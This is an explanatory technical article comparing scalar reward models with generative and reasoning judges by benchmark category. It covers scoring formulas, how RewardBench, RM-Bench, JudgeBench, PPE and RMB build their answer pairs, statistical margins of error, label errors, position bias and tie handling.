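# Scalar reward models and generative judges compared by category of prompt

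## The two kinds of reward model and the categories they are tested on

A reward model scores or ranks the answers that another language model gives to a prompt. The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and many later chat assistants. Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they collect comparisons in which people or other language models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns to predict those picks, and its output replaces human raters while the language model is trained.

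*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways developers use a reward model's output. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers to a set of prompts and keep the top-ranked ones as new training data. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the assistant's weights. The assistant writes N answers, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

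For much of mathematics and code, a program can compare an answer with a known result or run it against tests, and developers can train on that signal directly, without a reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that training everywhere else still depends on a learned reward model. A high mathematics score on a reward model benchmark therefore matters most when there is no answer key, for instance when someone wants the best of sixteen attempts at a new problem.

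### One number per answer

A scalar reward model outputs a single number per answer and writes no text. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, describes the usual way to build one, which is to replace the layers of a language model that choose the next word with one linear layer that has one output. The input is the prompt plus one answer, so comparing two answers means running the model on each separately and seeing which number is higher.

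The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The usual training formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers and $r$ for the score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

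Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the first answer is the preferred one. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct ordering:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

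For the scores above, the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability of the correct ordering drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the correct ordering, so a pair contributes most to training when the model orders it wrongly and little once the model separates it well.

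The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Raw scores from two reward models also cannot be compared, since each model has its own range.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how close the scores for right and wrong answers can be. One answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Another is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The scalar model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. A benchmark would count the first comparison as a success and the comparison with the longer answer as a failure, without recording either margin.

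Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a borderline case. It trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but one can still score an answer by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. This produces a number and no text, so DPO models used this way belong with the scalar models. However, *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a group of DPO models under "GenRMs", its heading for generative reward models. A reader who relies on that heading will compare scalar models with other models that produce no text.

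### A verdict in writing

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict or score as text. Given the two short answers about the cat, it might write that the thought experiment concerns superposition, that the second answer names entanglement, and that the first answer is therefore better. A small program then extracts the verdict from the text. Unlike the scalar model, the judge can write the decisive word in its output and build on it in the next sentence, though whether it does so depends on the prompt and on its training.

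The simplest version is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model instructed to compare answers but not specially trained to do so. The instructions matter a good deal. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried two prompts in *JudgeBench*. With the "vanilla" prompt, the judge is asked only for the preferred answer. With the longer prompt, taken from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the judge first writes its own answer to the question, then analyses both candidates, and then decides.

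Developers can also train a judge to write critiques by fine-tuning a language model on human preferences or on verdicts from a stronger model such as GPT-4. The resulting judge is specialized but still produces text. Prometheus 2 and the Skywork critics, which appear in many results tables, are judges of this kind.

A reasoning judge writes out extended reasoning before its verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained such judges by reinforcement learning. Every training item comes with a known better answer, so the algorithm can mark the verdict right or wrong even when the prompt, such as a request for a poem, has no correct answer. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the candidates. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), the judges of *RM-R1* (2025) instead begin with a rubric, a written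 list of criteria, and then apply it to the answers.

These labels overlap. Tan and colleagues also ran the longer prompt on OpenAI's o3-mini and on DeepSeek-R1, general models that reason at length by default. These models are reasoning judges although nobody trained them to judge. Long reasoning also costs money on every comparison, and Xue and colleagues try to use it selectively. Their system answers a prompt several times in parallel and skips the long reasoning if at least 80% of the answers agree. About 58% of their benchmark items met that threshold.

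Judges also differ in how many answers they receive at once. In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. In single-answer scoring (often called "pointwise"), it receives one answer and writes a rating, for example from 1 to 10. The pairwise format allows direct comparison, but it is open to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. It is also poorly suited to cases where there is only one answer to rate. Single-answer scoring avoids both problems, but its ratings are coarse. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several of four candidates the same rating, which leaves no winner.

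*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) adds a hybrid, the semi-scalar model, which writes a critique and outputs a number. It also notes that a scalar model returns the same number every time, so running it again is useless, while a judge that samples its text can produce a different assessment on each run. Many such assessments can be combined by averaging or voting.

### Six benchmarks and where their wrong answers come from

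Most category scores in this field come from six benchmarks, which are still in use. Wang and colleagues tested their models on five of them in September 2026. The basic item in each benchmark is a prompt with a better answer and at least one worse answer. The basic score is accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model puts the better answer first. A category is a named part of a benchmark with its own accuracy. The benchmarks differ most in where the worse answers come from.

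RewardBench, the oldest benchmark, often takes its worse answers from a weaker model. Its Chat category, for example, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, or an answer rated 10 with one rated 1. Its Reasoning category pairs human-written solutions to mathematics problems with faulty ones from a model, and working programs with versions that contain a bug. Lambert and colleagues weight mathematics and code equally. In Safety, the better answer is a refusal for 490 prompts and a helpful response for the other 250, which only sound dangerous. The original total score also included a fifth part, Prior Sets, which was made from older preference data and counted at half weight.

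Liu and colleagues objected that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the stronger model's style. For RM-Bench they therefore drew both answers from the same model, GPT-4o, wherever they could. In mathematics and code they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used reference answers and unit tests to pick one correct and one incorrect attempt. For Chat they used a jailbreak prompt to plant factual errors in good answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. Safety has 284 harmful prompts, where an uncensored model supplied the bad answers, and 157 harmless ones, where an over-cautious GPT-4o supplied needless refusals. Each answer exists in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues give the size of Chat as 183 in their text and 129 in their table of statistics; the smaller figure fits the total of about 1,330 prompts in *AdaJudge* (2026).

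JudgeBench also relies on one model's natural mistakes. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o hard questions several times each and kept those it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The questions come from MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), LiveBench (logic puzzles and competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). A second check removed answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong only because of their formatting. Because pairs chosen this way may be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge, Tan and colleagues built another set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

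Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which consists of two benchmarks. For PPE Correctness, four models each answered every prompt 32 times, and an automatic check marked each answer. The accuracy test uses five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. PPE Preference uses human votes instead of an answer key. The 16,038 votes come from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the reply they like better. The accuracy score leaves out ties.

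*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also bases its labels on opinion, in this case GPT-4's. It collects answers from 14 models to real user prompts, and GPT-4 rates each answer on a five-point scale. Two answers with different ratings make a pair if the gap is below 2.5 points. Human annotators agreed with these labels on 75.4% of a sample for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Their agreement with RewardBench's labels on helpfulness was no higher, at 74.8%. RMB also has best-of-N lists, in which the reward model must rank one winner above each of two to five losers.

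RewardBench 2 mixes methods and changes the format so that each prompt has one better answer and three worse ones. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users.

- Factuality combines natural errors with errors that a model made on instruction. The labels rest on agreement between two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with human spot checks.
- Precise Instruction Following attaches a rule to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks compliance. All four answers come from the same model, so that general quality stays roughly level.
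- In Math, Malik and colleagues took the majority answer of several strong models as the key and then verified every item by hand.
- In Safety, one answer declines the request, at least in part, and three comply.
- Focus sets one relevant answer against three that miss the question.
- Ties has questions with many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Its score depends on whether all right answers beat all wrong ones, and on whether that gap exceeds the spread among the right ones.

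| Benchmark | Categories and number of items | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat 358; Chat Hard 456; Safety 740; Reasoning 1,431 (mathematics 447, code 984) | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality 475; Precise Instruction Following 160; Math 183; Safety 450; Focus 495; Ties 102 | 25%, except Ties |
| RM-Bench | Chat 129; Code 228; Math 529; Safety 441 | 50% |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge 154; Reasoning 98; Math 56; Coding 42 | 50% |
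| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs, with overlapping subsets that include instruction following (4,583) and mathematics (2,564) | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts from MMLU-Pro (knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (instruction following) | 50% |
| RMB | Helpfulness 10,067 pairs and 2,109 lists; Harmlessness 7,064 pairs and 1,677 lists | 50% for pairs; 17% to 33% for lists |

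Comparing accuracies across rows requires the guessing rates in the last column. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on RewardBench but twice the guessing rate on RewardBench 2. On RMB's lists, the guessing rate falls as the list gets longer. Random scores put the winner first one time in three against two losers, and one time in six against five. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues show each pair to a judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that picked at random each time would score 25%. A scalar model with random scores would still get 50%, because the order of the answers does not affect its scores.

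The benchmarks also share some questions, so agreement between two of them partly reflects that overlap. RewardBench and RM-Bench both use code problems from HumanEvalPack and safety prompts from XSTest. PPE Correctness shares MATH problems with RM-Bench and MMLU-Pro questions with JudgeBench.

### Similar names, different tests

Chat Hard in RewardBench, Focus in RewardBench 2 and Chat in RM-Bench all appear to test demanding conversation, but each defines a bad answer differently.

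In Chat Hard, the typical bad answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different instruction. Of the category's 456 items, 419 come from LLMBar, a test set whose adversarial part is designed to fool language models acting as judges. No other category includes material designed against generative judges. The remaining 37 items pair ordinary answers of nearly equal quality, with the better one rated 7 or 8 and the worse one 5 or 6.

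The Focus category uses the LLMBar method throughout. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The good answer gives those reasons, while the bad ones discuss the bombings' effect on international relations, their environmental damage and the shift in American public opinion. Even if everything in the bad answers is true, a reward model can reject them by checking each one against the prompt, which requires little knowledge of history.

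In RM-Bench's Chat category, the bad answer is fluent and on topic but gets a fact wrong, for example by confusing entanglement with superposition. Both answers respond to the question, so a reward model can't identify the better one just by checking them against the prompt. It also needs accurate information about the subject, in this example physics. This makes the category more like RewardBench 2's Factuality or JudgeBench's Knowledge than like the other two chat tests, and it would be a mistake to average the three chat tests into one score.

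Categories with plainer names have the same problem. "Math" means competition problems in JudgeBench and everyday users' questions, some of them about chemistry, in RewardBench 2. In PPE Preference, the preferred reply to a mathematical prompt is whichever one a visitor liked better, and it may be wrong. The preferred answer in RewardBench 2's Safety category is always the more cautious one, while in about a third of the Safety items in RewardBench and RM-Bench it is the one that helps. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, treat the two parts of RM-Bench's Safety category separately for much of their analysis. This is sensible, because a reward model that favours refusals whatever the prompt would do well on one part and badly on the other.

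### The claim about checkable answers

Many expect reasoning judges to outperform scalar models mainly on verifiable tasks, where answers can be checked against a known result, a test or a rule. The rationale is that a judge can work through a mathematics problem and compare results, but reasoning cannot settle which of two sound replies a person would prefer. If they are right, reasoning judges should have a large advantage in mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and little or none in open-ended chat and safety.

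## Reading a table of category scores

At first glance, the results table of RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) supports this expectation. Five of its rows appear below, with the overall average and three of the six categories. The average also includes the other three, which are Factuality, Precise Instruction Following and Ties.

| Model | Kind | Average | Math (183 items) | Safety (450) | Focus (495) |
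|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | listed as a judge | 82.1 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 76.5 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar, from 2024 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |

Skywork's model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points on average, including 8.6 points on Safety and 17.9 on Focus. But it trails by 12.2 points on Math, where its error rate is more than twice Gemini's (22.4% against 10.2%). Gemini is therefore the better of the two for ranking solutions to calculus problems, despite its lower average.

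The "Kind" column needs some care, because the original table marks only language models used as judges, with an asterisk. Skywork's model is clearly a scalar model, since Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained it with only the Bradley-Terry objective. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are clearly prompted judges. LMUnit is harder to classify. Contextual AI trained it to score an answer against a test written in plain language, so it is a specialised scorer built on a language model. Malik and colleagues give it the asterisk, and Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, also list it with the judges, but its scores look more like those of a scalar model, with Focus very high and Math in the low seventies.

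Whether LMUnit counts as a judge matters for any claim that "the best judge scores X". If it counts, the best judge is 1.6 points behind Skywork's model on Focus (the Llama version of LMUnit is closer, at 97.0). If it doesn't, the highest Focus score among the judges in the table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 92.1, which is 6.3 points behind Skywork's model.

Even when it is clear which kind of model each row describes, comparing two rows gives only weak evidence about scalar models and judges in general. The two prompted judges above differ by 14.9 points on Math, more than the gap between Gemini and Skywork's model. GPT-4o, also a prompted judge, scored 62.3 on Math, below both scalar models in the table.

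### How large a gap has to be

The 183 Math items are a sample of the questions that the benchmark could have contained, and another 183 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically move. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 3.1 points for Skywork's 77.6% on Math and 2.2 points for Gemini's 89.8%. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{3.1^2 + 2.2^2}$, or about 3.8 points, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, or about 7.5 points. The gap of 12.2 points is well outside that margin, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 20 points.

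The same calculation for other pairs of rows gives the following gaps, in points, with their margins.

| Comparison | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro minus Skywork-V2 | +12.2 ± 7.5 | −8.6 ± 3.4 | −17.9 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 minus INF-ORM | +5.0 ± 9.1 | −6.9 ± 3.3 | −4.1 ± 4.0 |
| LMUnit minus Skywork-V2 | −4.9 ± 8.8 | −5.4 ± 3.1 | −1.6 ± 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro minus Claude Opus 4 | +14.9 ± 7.7 | −1.4 ± 4.1 | −5.7 ± 4.6 |

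The second row is the useful one for assessing the claim about checkable answers. Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM have the same average, and Claude Opus 4, the judge, is ahead on Math and behind on Safety and Focus, as in the first row. But its Math lead could easily be due to chance, its Focus deficit is only just larger than its margin, and its Safety deficit is almost certainly real.

The margins of error on Math are wide because the category is small and because accuracies in the seventies vary more from sample to sample than accuracies in the nineties. Two models scoring around 75% on Math need to differ by about 9 points for the gap to be meaningful, compared with 4 points for models scoring around 90% on Safety or Focus.

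These margins apply only if the reader chose the comparison in advance. Malik and colleagues' table of top models has 21 rows, which make 210 pairs and, across six categories, 1,260 gaps. About 60 of those would exceed a 95% margin even if all the models were equally good, so anyone who scans the table for striking gaps needs a wider margin. The Math gap between Gemini and Skywork's model is also larger than its 99% margin of about 9.8 points.

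Some papers use "±" to show the variation between training runs instead. Xu and colleagues report an 8-billion-parameter judge at 66.54 ± 0.15 on Math, where 0.15 is the standard deviation across three training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same 183 items. This figure doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 183 items, which is roughly 3.5 points, more than twenty times as large.

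### Counting the items on which two models differ

The calculation above treats the two models as if each had sat its own exam. In fact they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. A paired test uses this. It ignores the items that both models got right or both got wrong, and looks only at those on which exactly one was right. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right. Then

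$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Skywork's model got 142 Math items right and Gemini about 164. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 51 items, and the formula would give the same 7.5-point margin as before. If Gemini got everything right that Skywork's model did, plus 22 more, the margin would shrink to 4.7 points. If the two models never failed on the same item, it would grow to 8.1 points. The gap of about 12 points is larger than the margin in all three cases, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how much their errors overlap.

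Claude Opus 4 got 137 Math items right and INF-ORM got 128, a lead of about five points. Whether that lead is statistically significant depends on how many items the two models differed on. The paired margin of error could be anywhere from 3.1 to 10.7 points, depending on that number. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results, compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with 3.84, where $b$ is the number of items only Claude got right and $c$ is the number only INF-ORM got right. The lead would pass if the models differed on 21 items or fewer, for instance with $b=15$ and $c=6$. Category accuracies alone can't show how many items they differed on.

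Item-level results that would settle such cases are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* records what each system was asked, how it answered and how each answer scored. Its entry for RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 188 subjects and 1,824 items, compared with 1,865 prompts in the full benchmark. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and released every response. Their panel includes six reward models, one of which is Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, so a reader can compare it with any of the judges there. Their copy of RewardBench 2 is also smaller than the original, with 149 Math items instead of 183.

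When a judge rates answers one at a time and gives two of them the same top rating, Malik and colleagues award half a point if one of the two is correct. Gemini's Math score appears to include partial credit, since no whole number of items out of 183 comes to 89.8%. About 2% of the rows in the Stanford data have fractional scores. McNemar's test can't use these rows, but one can still compare two models by subtracting their scores item by item and taking the standard error of the mean difference.

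### Errors in the answer key

A margin of error accounts for chance in which questions went into the benchmark, but not for questions whose labelled answer is wrong. Land and Bikel looked for these by checking whether stronger models agree with a label more often than weaker ones, as they should, or less often. In RewardBench 2, they flagged 9% of Math items, 7% of Safety items and 10% of Focus items as likely errors. GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments on both sides and judged 81% of flagged items across all the benchmarks to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. One Safety prompt is a request for the script of a *Game of Thrones* episode. The answer labelled correct is a refusal on copyright grounds, and a short fan-fiction outline is labelled wrong.

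Such errors don't necessarily hurt all models equally. On preference benchmarks, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model agreed with flagged labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have seen benchmark data in training, or that its developers optimised too closely for benchmarks like these. They also point out that a model could use the same rule of thumb that produced the labels, and that response data can't show which explanation is right.

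A 40-point difference in agreement on a tenth of the items accounts for roughly 4 points on Focus and 3 on Safety. In the worst case, where one model accepts every flagged label and the other rejects every one, the flagged items could account for 10 of the 17.9 points between Skywork's model and Gemini on Focus, leaving a gap of more than 7. On Safety, the worst case leaves only about 1 point of the 8.6, which is within the margin of error. The flagged items are less likely to explain the Math gap, because Gemini leads there and strong models tend to reject the labels on these items.

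### What the average does to the ranking

Malik and colleagues compute the final score as an unweighted average of the six categories. Since Math has 183 items and Focus has 495, one Math item moves the average 2.7 times as much as one Focus item.

If every prompt counted equally instead, the order would change. Skywork's model would have 88.7 and LMUnit 86.7, followed by INF-ORM with 81.3, Claude Opus 4 with 81.1 and Gemini with 80.4 (treating the Ties score as an accuracy). Gemini would go from three points ahead of Claude and INF-ORM to slightly behind both, because its best categories relative to those two, Math and Precise Instruction Following, are small and its weakest, Focus, is the largest. Neither way of averaging is the correct one. The number of prompts in a category depends on how many usable ones remained after filtering, not on what a particular user needs.

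The small categories also make the average noisier than you would expect from 1,865 prompts. Math, Precise Instruction Following and Ties contain 24% of the prompts but get half the weight in the average. For Skywork's model and Gemini, they contribute about 85% of the average's sampling variance. The difference between two averages near the top of the table has a margin of error of about 3 points. Skywork's lead of 4.6 points over Gemini is larger than that, but its lead of 2.0 over LMUnit is not. Further down, eight models have averages between 75.3 and 76.7, and I would not treat their order as meaningful.

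Focus accounts for 3.0 of the 4.6 points by which Skywork's model leads Gemini, but Focus scores predict performance elsewhere less well than most category scores do. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87), and their Math scores were especially good predictors for mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties scores had lower correlations, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the choice of benchmarks, none of which directly tests those two skills.

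A reader with a particular use in mind can replace the equal weights with their own. Gemini overtakes Skywork's model once Math has about 40% of the total weight, compared with 17% in the official average, and the other five categories share the rest equally. A weight of 40% is low for a tutoring service that mostly handles algebra, but probably too high for a general assistant.

An average can also hold steady while the score in one category drops sharply. Xu and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to update judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3.1 points on Math and 9.9 on Focus but lost 23.8 on Safety, and its average rose from 67.1 to 67.4.

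### Judges from 2026

The judges in the official table are at least a year old, and the table has little data on models trained specifically as reasoning judges. The comparison table of Liu, Zeng and colleagues has no RewardBench 2 scores for RM-R1, J1 or two similar judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) supplies some of the missing data. RRM-32B, a reasoning judge from 2025, scored 76.7 on Math, 55.1 on Safety and 78.9 on Focus. A 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 61.5, 31.5 and 64.4 in the same categories.

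Yue and colleagues also tested newer judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model from 2026. They ran it once with a plain prompt and once with an "evaluation skill", a reusable written guide for comparing answers in a given category. A language model wrote each guide using 100 labelled items from the category, and the remaining items formed the test set. The table below compares these scores with those of Xu and colleagues' judges, which date from October 2026 but are built on older Qwen3 models.

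| Judge | Published | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | June 2026 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with skill | June 2026 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B, with skill | June 2026 | 67.5 | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B judge, after update | October 2026 | 70.0 | 50.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-14B judge, after update | October 2026 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 89.8 |

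With the skill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matches Skywork's model on Safety and comes within about 6 points on Focus. Its average over the five categories that Yue and colleagues used (all but Ties) is 86.8, compared with 84.7 for Skywork's official scores on the same five. Only the judge's instructions changed between the first two rows, not its weights, and its Safety score rose by 28 points, over three times the Safety gap between Gemini and Skywork's model. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, since its guide came from labelled items of the same benchmark and may contain the benchmark's conventions about what counts as a better answer.

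The Math scores from June are based on only 83 items, because 100 of the 183 were used to write the guide. The score of 84.7 therefore has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, too wide to distinguish it from Gemini's 89.8 or Skywork's 77.6.

Other recent scores with the same category names aren't comparable. *RM-OPD* (October 2026), a paper on training generative judges, splits each four-answer item into three pairwise comparisons, which raises the score expected from random guessing from 25% to 50%. A judge that gets 90% of these comparisons right would choose the correct answer over all three wrong ones on about 73% of prompts, if its errors were independent.

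We found no RewardBench 2 category scores for the leading proprietary models of 2026. The closest substitute is Land and Bikel's data, whose panel includes GPT-5.4. Their paper focuses on label errors and each model's overall ability, but anyone can compute category accuracies from the responses they released.

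## How the test procedure can change the winner

A judge's score depends partly on which answer the testers put first, whether they show the judge one answer or two, how many verdicts they collect and how they handle ties. Testers have almost none of these choices with a scalar model. When Whitehouse and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter reasoning judge, J1-Llama-70B, on PPE Correctness in several ways, its accuracy ranged from 61.2% to 74.8%.

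| Procedure | Texts written per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers together, one order | 1 | 72.9 |
| Both answers together, right in both orders | 2 | 61.2 |
| Both answers together, one order, vote over 32 verdicts | 32 | 73.7 |
| One answer at a time, one score each | 2 | 65.0 |
| One answer at a time, mean of 32 scores each | 64 | 74.8 |
| Scalar model for comparison (DeepSeek-BTRM-27B) | 0 | 66.7 |

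The single-answer rows come from a separate version of the judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained on the same 22,000 preference pairs to score one answer at a time. They took the scalar model's result from earlier work. The judge beats the scalar model in three rows and loses in two, so one row alone could support either conclusion.

### Which answer comes first

The order of the answers matters most for weaker judges. Whitehouse and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, as a prompted judge on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. It was right on 67.4% of them in one order and on 42.3% with the answers swapped. It was right in both orders on only 32.3%, which is less than half of the pairs it got right in the first order.

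EvalPlanner-Llama-8B, an earlier reasoning judge of the same size, leans the opposite way, scoring 38.2% in the first order and 62.8% in the second. A tester who used only the first order would put EvalPlanner 29 points behind Llama, while one who used only the second would put it more than 20 points ahead. When a judge has to be right in both orders, the two are only two points apart, at 32.3% and 30.3%.

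Position bias can also be large when accuracy is similar in both orders. On PPE Correctness, Llama scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs and changed its verdict on 44.1%. Presumably the better answer comes first about as often as it comes second, so favouring one position adds about as many correct verdicts as it removes. A judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% in either order and 0% if both verdicts had to be right. The share of changed verdicts is therefore a better measure of position bias than the difference between the two accuracies.

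Training reduces the problem but does not remove it. J1-Llama-70B was trained on pairs in both orders and prompted not to let the order influence its decision, but it still changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version with a reward only when it was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the share of changed verdicts fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and accuracy in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%, so a leaderboard that tests only one order would show this improvement as a small drop.

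A scalar model has no such loss, because it scores each answer separately, so JudgeBench's both-orders rule costs only the judge points.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same starting model as J1-Llama-70B. The scalar model scored 73.7% on the same 350 pairs, compared with J1's official score of 60.0%. But J1 was right on 68.9% of pairs with the responses in one order and 72.6% in the other, an average of 70.7%. Against that average, the scalar model's lead shrinks from 13.7 points to 3, which is well within the margin of error for 350 pairs.

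Averaging the two orders gives half a point for a split verdict, which suits a user who would settle disagreements by tossing a coin. The stricter score is more relevant to a user who would discard pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order, such as when filtering training data. On JudgeBench, a user who did this with J1-Llama-70B would keep about 79% of the pairs, and the judge would be right on about 76% of those. Comparing that 76% with the scalar model's 73.7% would be unfair, because a user could also discard pairs that the scalar model scores nearly equally.

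The scoring rule can differ between benchmarks in the same results table. Whitehouse and colleagues follow earlier papers in reporting results for one random order of the responses on PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but for both orders on JudgeBench. Some of the drop from a judge's RM-Bench score to its JudgeBench score comes from JudgeBench's stricter rule.

### Ties, ratings and rankings

Showing a judge one answer at a time removes position bias but makes ties possible. With J1's single-answer prompt, the judge gives a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. That allows 101 scores, but J1-Llama-70B still gave both answers the same score on 13.7% of PPE Correctness pairs and 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Exact ties are rare for scalar models, whose raw scores have many more decimal places.

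Whitehouse and colleagues count a tie as a failure. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give partial credit when the correct answer ties for first place. The credit equals the average score of a random choice among the tied answers, which is half a point for a two-way tie and a quarter of a point when all four tie. If J1-Llama-70B got half a point for each tie on PPE Correctness, its score would rise from 65.0% to about 71.9%, higher than the scalar model's in the table above, with no change to its assessments.

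Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge:

- With the rating prompt, the judge sees one answer at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, which is where the frequent ties come from.
- With the ranking prompt, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. This avoids ties but brings back position bias, and four answers can stand in 24 different orders.

Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge and report the higher score, because nobody has settled on the best way to prompt a judge and they wanted to give these models their best chance. The scalar models had one attempt each. Even if the two prompts were equally good, keeping the higher score would raise a judge's average by up to about half a point by luck.

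The benefit is larger when one prompt really is better for a given judge. That isn't unfair to anyone who goes on to use the same prompt, but the main results table doesn't show which prompt produced each row. A developer who sees Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5 and then asks it to choose among four answers may be using the weaker of the two methods. (Its fractional Math score suggests that the published result came from ratings.)

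### Averaging many scores

Averaging many sampled scores gives finer distinctions than a single score, so fewer answers tie. With 32 scores per answer, single-answer J1-Llama-70B rose from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, and much of that gain comes from breaking ties. Choosing at random in each tied pair would have brought the judge to about 71.9%, so only about 3 of the 10 points are an improvement over random tie-breaking.

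On PPE Preference, where the labels are human votes, averaging raised the same judge's score from 50.6% to 65.1%. The first score is close to chance, but the judge may not have been guessing, because every tie counts as a failure. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report the share of ties for this benchmark. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties, giving half credit for each would raise the 50.6% to about 63%.

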